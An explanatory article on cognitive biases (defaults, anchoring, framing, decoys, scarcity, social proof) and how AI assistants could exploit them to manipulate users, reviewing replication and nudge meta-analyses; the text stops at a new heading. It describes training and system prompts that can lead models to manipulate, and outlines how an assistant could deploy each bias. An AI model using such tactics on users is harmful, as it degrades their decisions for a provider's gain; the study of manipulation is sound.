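# Cognitive Biases and AI: How Persuasion and Decision Support Could Exploit Them

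## Cognitive biases and what it means to exploit one

A cognitive bias is a predictable departure of judgment, memory or choice from a stated standard, such as logic, accuracy or the person's own goals. Psychologists trace many biases to heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually produce good enough judgments quickly when people lack the time or information to work a question out. Advertisers and political campaigners have long used these biases. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can talk with people individually and remember what they say, and they increasingly give advice on purchases, health and politics. Such systems could help users correct their biases, but they could also exploit them. Biases are easier to exploit than ordinary mistakes because they are more predictable.

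A shopper asks an online assistant for a phone plan. The assistant shows her a $15 monthly plan and a $25 one, with the $25 plan listed first and its box already ticked. She uses little data, so the $15 plan would be enough. She could change the selection, but she is busy and the form looks complete, so she presses "confirm". The ticked box is a default, the option that takes effect if she does nothing. Defaults, together with the order and wording of the options, make up what behavioural scientists call choice architecture. The assistant didn't lie to her or threaten her, and it gave her no reasons to choose the $25 plan, so it is hard to say whether it wronged her and, if so, how.

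### Errors of the mind, or a bad fit with the surroundings

Much of the modern study of biases goes back to *Judgment under uncertainty* (1974), in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people replace hard questions about probability with easier ones. They compared this to judging distance partly by how sharp an object looks. That rule works because farther objects do look blurrier, but it makes people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air.

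Representativeness is a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how much he resembles its typical member. In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 engineers and lawyers. Some were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high for those told there were 70 engineers. Both sets of participants gave essentially the same answers. With no sketch, people used the proportions correctly. When a sketch gave no hint of the man's job, they put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, whichever proportions they had heard. An uninformative description was enough to make people ignore the proportions, so a seller who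 wants a customer to ignore a figure may not need to hide it.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has for decades disputed the lesson that others drew from such results. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as efficient processes that ignore part of the information, and treats how well a given heuristic performs as an open empirical question. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) borrows the economist Herbert Simon's comparison of the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, both of which one has to look at to understand the cut. On this view, whether a heuristic is rational depends on how well it fits the environment in which it is used, and Gigerenzer calls this fit ecological rationality.

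Gigerenzer (2018) also argues, in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, that psychologists are themselves biased towards seeing systematic error where there is only random error or none. He thinks some biases can be overcome by presenting the facts better. Of 160 gynaecologists, only 21% could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer when the figures were given as conditional probabilities. After they learned to convert the figures into counts (so many women out of every hundred), 87% could. He also cites a 2016 review by Hal Arkes and colleagues, who looked for evidence that biases make people poorer, sicker or unhappier and found little. None of over 100 studies of people with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) showed that a trader could keep taking a person's money by going round the circle. Gigerenzer concedes that missing evidence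 of harm does not prove that there is none.

These positions are closer than the debate suggests. Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "quite useful", and Gigerenzer accepts that people make errors. The two sides disagree about which standard a judgment should meet and how often heuristics fail in everyday life.

That second disagreement looks different when somebody else designs the surroundings. Accepting the default is sensible when whoever set it knows more than you do and wishes you well, as with a camera's automatic mode. The same habit costs the phone shopper $10 a month, although her reasoning hasn't changed. Exploiting a bias therefore means arranging a person's surroundings so that a shortcut that normally serves her produces the answer somebody else wants. In a conversation with an AI system, those surroundings consist largely of what the system's output includes and omits. So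 the ecological view implies a risk, though readers often find it reassuring. The better a shortcut works in ordinary life, the more people rely on it, and the more someone can gain by controlling the conditions under which they use it. Gigerenzer himself comes close to this point when he warns of "Big Nudging", the use of large amounts of data to steer people's goals and preferences on a mass scale.

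His evidence on costs should also be read narrowly. In the studies of preference reversals, where people rank two options differently depending on how the experimenter asks, the reversals largely disappeared once participants got financial feedback or someone traded against them. The phone shopper gets no such feedback, because she never sees the bill she would have had on the other plan. Those experiments are least reassuring about exploitation like this, where the victim can't see what it costs her.

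### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion, in the broad sense common in AI research, is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, for example through a bias or a false impression. Under the paper's full definition, an AI output is manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely to shape, reinforce or change beliefs, preferences or behaviour; it does so by exploiting biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Without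 the last condition, almost any answer might count as manipulative, because even the first item in a list gets extra attention.

Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. The assistant would deceive the shopper if it told her that the $15 plan had sold out. Coercion instead removes every acceptable alternative, as if the assistant threatened to cancel her number unless she upgraded. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, point out that a coerced person can still think clearly and knows what is happening and why she gives in. A manipulated person, however, may have no idea why she chose as she did.

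A nudge is a change in choice architecture that shifts behaviour without removing options or changing their cost much. The term comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who give the example of a cafeteria that puts healthier food within easy reach. A design can be a nudge regardless of who benefits. A dark pattern is an interface or chatbot design that steers users towards what benefits the provider at their expense. The ticked $25 box is both, because it steers users without removing their options and benefits the provider at their expense. Dark patterns can also occur in conversation, as when a companion chatbot pleads with a lonely user not to log off.

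Philosophers have not agreed on what makes an influence manipulative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle sorts most proposals into three families: manipulation bypasses reason, is a kind of trickery, or is a kind of pressure. Susser and his co-authors belong to the first family because they define manipulation as hidden influence. Their view fits defaults and framing well, since these work best on people who do not notice them, but it fits nagging and guilt trips badly, since the target notices these and most people still call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues accept that tactics the target notices are not manipulation. If you know that somebody is working on your guilt, they argue, either you cannot resist, which makes it coercion, or you can, and a bad reason moved you. Trickery accounts hold that a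 manipulator induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear or attention fixed on the wrong thing. They also struggle to explain nagging, which is the case pressure accounts handle best.

Whether manipulation is defined as hidden influence or as trickery matters less for the exploitation of biases, since the two definitions classify most cases the same way. The difference matters more for companion chatbots, whose methods can be emotional and quite open. Actual conversations also mix methods. El-Sayed and colleagues, for example, describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body.

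### Two hard cases

If the assistant instead ticks the $15 plan because the shopper's usage shows that it suits her, she saves $10 a month without ever noticing the tick. Defenders of nudging say that some option has to come first, so there can be no harm in choosing a good one. Noggle replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle anyone to bump a rival for a job out of the door on the way to the interview. Susser and colleagues give an example closer to the phone plan. Your friends know that you worry about your weight and that you plan an evening of drinking you yourself think unwise, so they quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You stay sober, which you yourself consider the better decision, but Susser and colleagues would still say your friends manipulated you, because you couldn't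 see the plan you were acting on.

They do not condemn helpful defaults in general. They say that most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are open and work to correct a weakness. El-Sayed and colleagues rank mechanisms by risk and place changes to the choice environment in the middle, below deception and above personalisation. The case depends on whether the shopper can see the influence and weigh it. A note beside the box that the cheaper plan covers what she used last month gives her a reason she can check. A box ticked without explanation relies on her inattention, which the company's pricing team could later exploit by ticking the other box.

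The other case involves no falsehood. An assistant that sells home insurance tells a user, correctly, that burglaries in his district have doubled in a year, but leaves out that they rose from one home in 1,000 to two. He buys the most expensive cover. On a trickery account this is manipulation, because a fear can be out of proportion even when no belief is false. Susser and colleagues agree that true statements can be used to manipulate. Minnesota once told its citizens, correctly, that 90% of them paid their taxes, and they call this plausibly manipulative if the state hid its purpose. El-Sayed and colleagues would call the insurance pitch cherry-picking, the selective sharing of relevant information.

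An appeal to fear is not necessarily manipulative, though. Noggle observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that graphic pictures of the effects of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they teach the viewer nothing new. This is probably because the danger is about as bad as the pictures suggest. His harder example is a surgeon who can say either that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die of it. Some evidence suggests that more patients accept the operation when they hear the first wording, and a surgeon who gives both figures still has to put one first. The burglary example is easier to fix. The assistant left out the burglary rate, two homes in 1,000, which would bring the fear into proportion with the risk.

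### Harm from the method and harm from the result

Judging both cases requires distinguishing two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage a manipulative method itself does to a person's ability to make up her own mind. Outcome harm is the damage done by the resulting belief or choice. The ticked $25 plan causes both, while the silent $15 tick causes at most a little process harm. Honest persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an AI system that gives someone good reasons to eat better, after which he develops an eating disorder.

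The concept of process harm rests on a disputed premise. Many philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong to some degree, even when good results outweigh the wrong, but Noggle reports arguments from others who disagree. Sarah Buss argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that much manipulation, as in courtship, is benign. Sophie Gibert thinks that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Even for readers who agree with Buss or Gibert, the concept of process harm is useful in practice. Outcome harm depends on the user, since advice to count calories helps one person and endangers another who is already underweight. A developer can check transcripts for manipulative methods before releasing a product, whereas most legal definitions require a harmful result or the likelihood of one.

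Researchers can also measure process harm and outcome harm separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) uses how often a model produces manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm, and how much participants change their beliefs and actions as a proxy for outcome harm. It calls the second measure "persuasive" efficacy because honest arguments in the same chat may have caused some of the change.

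### Manipulation without a manipulator

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intent. Noggle raises the difficult example of an algorithm that tries out many layouts and notifications and keeps whichever ones raise purchases. It could settle on a design that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen it. Some philosophers drop the requirement of intent. Others keep it and speak of manipulation in a looser sense in cases like this. Michael Klenk argues that the fault is carelessness about whether an influence gives people reasons at all. The definition from El-Sayed's group avoids the problem because it depends on an output's method and likely effect rather than on motives.

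The example carries over to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. A language model learns to predict what comes next from a very large amount of text. Developers then shape how it answers through further training, called post-training, which often uses people's ratings of its replies. Since people cannot rate millions of replies, developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict a score such as user approval or belief change. They use its scores to choose among the language model's answers or to train it further. If manipulative replies score well, training will favour them even if nobody asked for them.

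Operators can also tell a model outright to manipulate users. They can do this in the system prompt, a set of instructions they place ahead of the conversation, normally out of the user's sight. Akbulut and colleagues used system prompts to create two versions of one model with the same kind of covert goal. They told one version to use specific manipulative cues, and told the other only to pursue the goal without deceiving. Comparing the two helps separate what a model does on command from what it does unasked.

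### Reading the size of an effect

Researchers report the results of influence experiments in a few standard units. A percentage point (pp) measures the difference between two percentages. If 30% of shoppers buy the more expensive plan when its box is left blank and 36% buy it when the box is already ticked, ticking the box adds 6 pp. This is also a relative rise of 20%, which sounds larger. Researchers use points in the same way for belief scales that run from 0 to 100. An average shift of 6 points can mean that everybody moved by 6, or that one person in ten moved by 60 and the rest did not move.

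Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. It makes results on different scales comparable. If average belief is 50 in one group and 56 in the other, and the standard deviation is 20, then *d* = 6/20 = 0.3. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores are bell-shaped, a *d* of 0.3 means that a random member of the second group scores higher than a random member of the first about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

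The odds ratio compares the odds of a yes-or-no outcome in two conditions. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 50% chance gives odds of 1 and a 60% chance gives odds of 1.5. Going from 50% to 60% is an odds ratio of 1.5 and a rise of 10 pp. For a rare event, the same ratio produces a much smaller rise, such as from 2% to just under 3%. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The 5.44 in the experiment with engineers and lawyers was the ratio of 70:30 odds to 30:70 odds, while the participants' answers implied a ratio of about 1.

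## Which biases in choice are strong and reliable

Psychologists have named well over a hundred biases, but many of the experiments behind them fail to replicate, and nobody could build a reliable sales tactic on an effect that doesn't replicate. A bias is worth worrying about if it appears again in new samples and also affects decisions outside the laboratory, when people's own money is at stake. Only a few biases in choice clearly meet both conditions.

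### What survives a repeat experiment

The best evidence comes from projects in which many laboratories run the same experiment following the same plan. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff et al., 2014), the first of the Many Labs projects, repeated 13 published effects in 36 samples. Ten replicated, including anchoring, framing and the sunk cost effect. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello et al., 2018) tested another 28 findings on 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of these (54%) gave a statistically significant result in the original direction, and the median effect size was *d* = 0.15, compared with 0.60 in the original studies.

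Both clear failures to replicate in the first project were tests of social priming, the idea that a faint cue can shift attitudes without the person noticing. In the original studies, a glimpse of the American flag made people more conservative, and a faded picture of banknotes behind the instructions made them more supportive of the existing social system. Across the project's 36 samples, both effects were close to zero.

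Ego depletion has fared no better. This theory holds that self-control draws on a limited store, which earlier effort drains. In a 1998 experiment, Roy Baumeister and colleagues sat hungry students in front of chocolates and made some eat radishes instead. The radish eaters then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for those who ate chocolate. Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) ran a standard test of the theory in 23 laboratories and found an effect size of *d* = 0.04. Kathleen Vohs, a long-time proponent, led another attempt in 36 laboratories (2021) and found *d* = 0.06.

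These results are evidence against the popular idea that a machine can manipulate users with hidden cues or wear down their willpower with a series of small tasks. A tedious cancellation form can still keep a user subscribed, simply because it takes time she would rather spend on something else.

### Defaults

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three reasons people keep a preselected option. They may read the default as advice (endorsement), treat it as something they already have and would lose by switching (endowment), or not want the bother of changing it (ease).

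The best-known experiment on defaults comes from Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). They asked people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% signed up. When the default was to donate, 82% stayed on the list. When nothing was preselected and people had to choose, 79% chose to donate. The opt-in result was much further from that 79% than the opt-out result was, even though the opt-in form looks more neutral.

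Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of opt-out with opt-in forms, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was *d* = 0.68, or about 27 percentage points where the outcome was a yes or a no. The default had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 comparisons, had no significant effect in ten, and backfired in two. Defaults were stronger in consumer choices than in environmental ones, and stronger when people took them as advice or as the status quo. This matters for the phone shopper because she went to the assistant for advice, so she has more reason to read its ticked box as a recommendation than she would a ticked box on a paper form.

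Much of the variation between these studies remains unexplained. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports that accounting for study features, subject area and the three mechanisms together reduced it by only 6.7%. It also cites defaults that failed in vaccination, organ donation and finance. The financial case shows that a default is much weaker when someone with access to the customer is working to undo it. In 2010 American regulators required banks to get a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on most debit-card purchases, which made paying no fee the default. *When Nudges Fail* (2013), by the legal scholar Lauren Willis, describes how banks persuaded many of the heaviest overdrafters to opt back in.

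The default effect also weakens when people have time. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, pooled with four pilot studies, in which short decision times increased the advantage of a default that favoured the desired action. With more time, the advantage was trivial or absent. A designer who sets the default therefore gains a good deal from also controlling how rushed the user feels.

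### Anchoring

An anchor is a number that pulls a later estimate towards itself, even if it carries no information. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people to say whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then to estimate it. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Other psychologists have since argued that considering an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, and both may happen.

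Anchoring is among the most robust effects in psychology. In the first Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues tested it with four questions, including one about the distance from San Francisco to New York. The effects ranged from about *d* = 1.2 to above 2, all larger than the 0.93 in the original study.

But those were guesses about facts that most people do not know. It is less certain that an arbitrary number also changes what people will pay. For *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, say whether they would pay it, and then bid. Students with digits in the top fifth bid about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth bid about $16. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis ran similar experiments for *On the Robustness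 of Anchoring Effects* (2012) and found only very weak effects. A random number is unlikely to have much effect on what people will pay for something they buy every week, such as milk, because they already have a price in mind.

To use an anchor, an adviser has to state a number first, on a subject where the other person has no firm figure in mind. Insurance, legal fees and home repairs are good examples. An AI system's estimate can also anchor people, such as a doctor who reads it before making her own.

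### Framing and loss aversion

In a framing effect, people choose differently when the same facts are described differently, for example when a surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. In *The Framing of Decisions* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while the other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the participants who read this version, 72% chose the certain option. Among other participants, who read that 400 people would die under the first programme, only 22% chose it, although the programmes were identical. When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment, the effect was about half as large (*d* of roughly 0.6, against 1.1 originally) but still considerable.

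Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, explains the reversal. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, rather than by the total wealth or welfare it leaves them with. The reference point is 600 deaths for "200 saved" and zero deaths for "400 die". Each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, which makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid a loss. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion.

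In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on the curve. If *x* is the change from the reference point, its felt value *v* is:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for a loss

Suppose a shop charges 100 units for cash and 110 for cards. If it advertises 100 and adds a card surcharge, a card user feels a loss of 10. Since 10^0.88 is about 7.6, the surcharge feels like −2.25 × 7.6, or −17.1. If the shop instead advertises 110 and offers 10 off for cash, the card user only misses a gain, which feels like −7.6. She pays 110 either way, but the surcharge hurts 2.25 times as much as the missed discount. The American credit card industry seems to have understood this early, since Richard Thaler noted in 1980 that its lobbyists wanted any price difference presented as a cash discount.

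The exponent also makes one loss of 100 feel smaller (−129) than ten separate losses of 10 (−171 in total). A seller therefore does best to combine fees into a single charge and list benefits one by one.

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated 17 of the 20 questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The questions ask people to choose between imagined gambles. One of the patterns they show is that people give extra weight to certainty. In 1979, 80% of people preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, even though both chances had been cut by the same proportion. In the pooled 2020 data, 16 of the 17 questions gave the original result, as did 12 of the 13 contrasts between questions. Within individual countries, 81% of the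 effects replicated, and 77% were smaller than in 1979.

Ruggeri and colleagues report two findings that limit how the theory could be exploited. Age, income and the other demographic details they collected did not consistently predict choices, so a seller could not use them to identify susceptible customers. They also cite an earlier large replication in which no individual showed all nine of the irrational patterns that researchers expected, so a bias that holds on average may be absent in a particular person.

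The 2.25 estimate is less reliable than the general pattern. It is a median from 25 graduate students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Alexander Brown and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates and arrived at 1.96, which would make the surcharge feel like −14.9. *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart, 2015) showed that the weight also depends on the other amounts people have just seen. People looked loss averse when the gains on offer ranged more widely than the losses, but not when the losses ranged more widely. Neither 2.25 nor any other single number is likely to be a constant of human nature.

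Designers can use this sensitivity because the reference point usually depends on wording. "Keep your 20% discount" presents the discount as something the user already has, while "get 20% off" doesn't. The tactic works best if the user never sees the other version. Whoever summarises the facts chooses the frame, and AI systems increasingly do the summarising.

### Decoys

A decoy is an option that hardly anybody wants, added to a menu to make another option look better. Ariely's example in *Predictably Irrational* (2008) is a subscription page of *The Economist* that offered web access for $59, the print edition for $125, or both for $125. Of 100 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 84 chose both, 16 chose the web and nobody chose print alone. When Ariely removed the print-only offer, 68 of another 100 chose the web and 32 chose both. The usual explanation is that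 people find it hard to compare web access at $59 with both at $125, but they can easily see that both is better than print alone at the same price, and this gives them a reason to choose both.

A swing of 52 percentage points from adding a useless option, or decoy, would be very valuable to a seller if it were dependable, but Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin doubted that it was. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), they found the effect when every product feature appeared as a number, such as a durability score, but it typically vanished when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who had discovered the effect in 1982, replied that it occurs only when shoppers notice that one option beats the decoy and don't already have a strong preference.

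Tables of phone plans, software tiers and insurance policies often meet those conditions because they consist almost entirely of numbers. To use a decoy, an assistant would need to control which options appear and which features it compares. For example, adding a second $25 plan with half the data would make the original $25 plan look like a better deal without making it any more useful to the shopper.

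### Sunk costs and present bias

Money people have already spent affects what they do next, apparently because they dislike feeling that they have wasted it. It should not, because they cannot get it back. For *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer had a university theatre charge season-ticket buyers either the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8, chosen at random. Over the first half of the season, those who paid $15 went to 4.11 plays on average, compared with 3.32 for those who paid $13 and 3.29 for those who paid $8. The difference had faded by the second half.

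The first Many Labs project used a different test, in which people imagined holding a ticket to a football game on a freezing day. Those who imagined having paid for the ticket were more eager to go than those who imagined getting it free. Klein and colleagues found a small but reliable effect, with *d* of about 0.3, slightly larger than in the study they were repeating. To use this effect, an interface needs a record of what the user has put in and a chance to mention it when she is thinking of leaving. A reminder that she has spent 40 minutes on a loan application may be accurate, but the time spent is not a reason to take a bad loan.

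Present bias is the extra weight people give to whatever happens now. In *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (1981), Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 today. The median answers were $20 for a month's wait, $50 for a year and $100 for ten years. These imply annual interest rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, so people wanted by far the highest rate for the shortest wait. Doubt about ever getting the money could explain some of this.

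Economists often model present bias by multiplying the value of everything in the future by a factor β below 1. Suppose β is 0.9, and cancelling a trial takes $8 worth of effort and saves $8.50 a month later. Today the saving feels like 0.9 × $8.50, or $7.65, which is less than the effort, so the user puts off cancelling. When she considers cancelling next month, both the effort and the saving are in the future, so β shrinks them equally and the saving still looks larger. So she plans to cancel next month, but when next month comes, she puts it off again.

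Present bias is stronger for effort than for money. In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger estimated β, where 1 means no bias, at about 0.97 for money and 0.90 for tedious work. The bias for money may be so small because people who receive money today rarely spend it today. The result for effort fits the way subscriptions make money. Signing up takes one click, payment starts later, and cancelling takes a phone call that customers can put off. A company can exploit the bias by controlling when payment and effort are required, without misleading customers about how much of either is involved.

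### Scarcity and social proof

People find a product more desirable when it is running out, partly because they assume others had good reason to buy it and partly because they fear missing their chance. Stephen Worchel, Jerry Lee and Akanbi Adewole (1975) offered students a cookie from a jar that held either ten or two. The students rated the same cookies as more desirable when there were only two, and even more so when they had just watched the supply shrink from ten to two.

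Field evidence on scarcity comes mostly from companies. *What Works in E-commerce* (2017), by Will Browne and Mike Swarbrick Jones, analysed 6,700 experiments on retail websites that used software from their employer, Qubit. Notices of low stock raised revenue per visitor by an estimated 2.9%, and countdown timers by 1.5%. These effects are small, even though Qubit sold the tools for running such campaigns and had no reason to underestimate them. They were still among the larger effects in the study, since most cosmetic changes to a website had none. To use scarcity, a seller needs a claim about stock or time that the buyer cannot check. A deadline also gives the buyer less time to decide, and defaults work best when decisions are quick.

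Social proof means taking other people's behaviour as a guide to one's own. It is sensible when others know more, as when a visitor to a strange town picks the crowded restaurant. Noah Goldstein, Robert Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius tested it on hotel guests in *A Room with a Viewpoint* (2008). A card asking guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment persuaded 35% of them, while a card that also said most other guests reused theirs persuaded 44%.

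The effect of social norms messages has held up worse than any of the others. Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, combined 89 trials with 85,759 people, in which health services and researchers told people what others did or approved of. The average effect on health behaviour was *d* = 0.1, and it disappeared after correction for journals' tendency to publish successes. No type of message did significantly better than the rest. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, re-examined 18 estimates from trials on towel reuse. The average effect shrank from 0.17 to 0.02 after correction, with moderate evidence that the true average is zero.

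Social proof probably influences people more when they have little else to go on. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let about 14,000 visitors to a website download unknown songs, and showed some of them how often others had downloaded each one. The counts made popular songs more popular, and a song that did well in one group of listeners could do badly in another. These visitors knew nothing about the 48 songs, whereas someone deciding whether to drink less already knows a lot about her own drinking. Most online shopping lies somewhere between the two. To exploit social proof, an interface would have to control which crowd the user sees and what she can find out for herself. Chatbots can make the same claims about crowds and dwindling stock in conversation.

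### The dispute over nudge sizes

Governments have turned many of these biases into nudges, so the debate over how well nudges work is also about how much small changes in a display can influence people. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 publications and reported an average effect size of *d* = 0.43 after a correction to the data. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had larger effects than information or reminders. Defaults alone averaged *d* = 0.62 before the correction.

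Publication bias can inflate estimates of how well nudges work. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of *d* = 0.1 and researchers test it on 50 people per group. Their estimate will typically be off by about 0.2 by chance, so it has to reach roughly 0.4 to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published success overstates this nudge's effect at least fourfold, and a meta-analysis will average those inflated estimates.

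*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of how publication bias might work. The estimated effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and got estimates between −0.01 and 0.08.

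The drop differed by type of nudge. For nudges that only provide information, Maier and colleagues found the data about 34 times as likely if the average effect was zero as if it was not. For structural nudges, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the data were inconclusive about whether there was an effect. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, that average was 0.23, with odds of about three to one in favour of an effect. Szaszi and colleagues were pessimistic about nudges but made an exception for defaults. So the evidence is better for rearranging options than for giving people information about them, though the 0.62 can't be taken at face value.

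DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of the problem of selective publication by including every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, teams that test nudges for governments. In total, they gathered 126 trials on 23 million people. In academic journals, the average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 33.4%. In the nudge units, it raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, or 8.0%. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

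Even the academic average of 8.7 pp depends partly on some odd studies. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, examined a paper in which signs saying that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same supposedly raised the organic share from 25% to 76%. The researchers had not randomly assigned shoppers to the signs. Without that paper, the average drops to 6.4 pp.

Data Colada also objects to averaging such different things, a criticism that applies to both sides. An average over defaults, calorie labels and reminder letters describes none of them. Maier and colleagues also found that effects differed between studies, and allowed that some nudges might work. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that the corrections that produce an average near zero assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around it, which implies many harmful nudges that nobody published.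 But 91% of the published estimates are positive, and the data are also consistent with most nudges doing very little and a few doing a lot. With a method that drops the symmetry assumption, the significant positive results average *d* = 0.60 after correction, and about 72% of them should replicate under identical conditions.

That 0.60 describes only the nudges that worked, and a designer cannot use it to predict which nudge will work next time. Some of the successful results are also odd. The largest effect in the data, *d* = 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions. Many customers finished their plates, so the amounts they ate hardly varied, and dividing by that small spread inflated the result. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

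Newer work suggests that effects are small on average but vary widely. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and training. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, but effects still differed considerably between interventions. Hardaker and colleagues estimated an average effect of zero for unpaid climate interventions, although a different set of correction models was inconclusive. Their 11 estimates for nudges shrank by about half, with only slight evidence for an effect.

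Which of these numbers matters depends on who is doing the nudging. A ministry that must choose one letter for a whole country should expect roughly the average effect. The top of the range matters more to a company that can test fifty layouts on its own customers and keep the best. Szaszi and colleagues estimate that most true effects fall within a full standard deviation either side of the average, though they suspect that publication bias produces much of that spread. Such testing is more reliable than intuition because, as Jachimowicz and colleagues note, the people who design choices often misjudge how strong a default will be.

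### How the biases compare

The biases below are ranked mainly by reliability, then by effect size. The order is partly a judgment, because the studies measure effects on different scales, such as a *d* for guesses about distances and a percentage of shop revenue. Anchoring ranks first on the evidence, but defaults are probably more useful to a seller because they directly affect what people buy.

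| Bias | Size | Reliability | Dependence on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Very large for estimates (*d* above 1); uncertain for prices | Very high for estimates | Moderate: weak when people already know the figure |
| Defaults | Large (*d* = 0.68, about 27 pp), probably less after correction | High: 46 of 58 comparisons positive | High: weaker with time to think or strong preferences |
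| Framing | Medium (*d* about 0.6) | High across countries, though smaller than at first | Moderate: depends on seeing one frame only |
| Loss aversion | Losses weigh about twice as much as gains | High on average | High: shifts with the reference point and the range of amounts |
| Sunk cost | Small (*d* about 0.3) | Fairly high | Moderate: fades with time |
| Present bias | Slight for money, larger for effort | Fairly high | High: depends on when costs and benefits arrive |
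| Decoy effect | Up to 52 pp in a numerical menu, often nothing elsewhere | Mixed | Very high: needs easy numerical comparison |
| Scarcity | About 3% more revenue per visitor | Uncertain: field evidence mostly from companies | High: needs a believable limit |
| Social proof | *d* = 0.1 for health messages, about zero after correction | Low for messages | High: stronger when people know little about the options |

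## Biases in memory, belief and perception, and what AI adds to them

Defaults, anchors and frames affect how people choose among options. Other biases act earlier, on what people remember and believe and, slightly, on what they see. If the phone shopper wrongly remembers running out of data last month, she will pick the $25 plan even if it isn't preselected, and she will think the choice was her own.

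### How a suggestion becomes a memory

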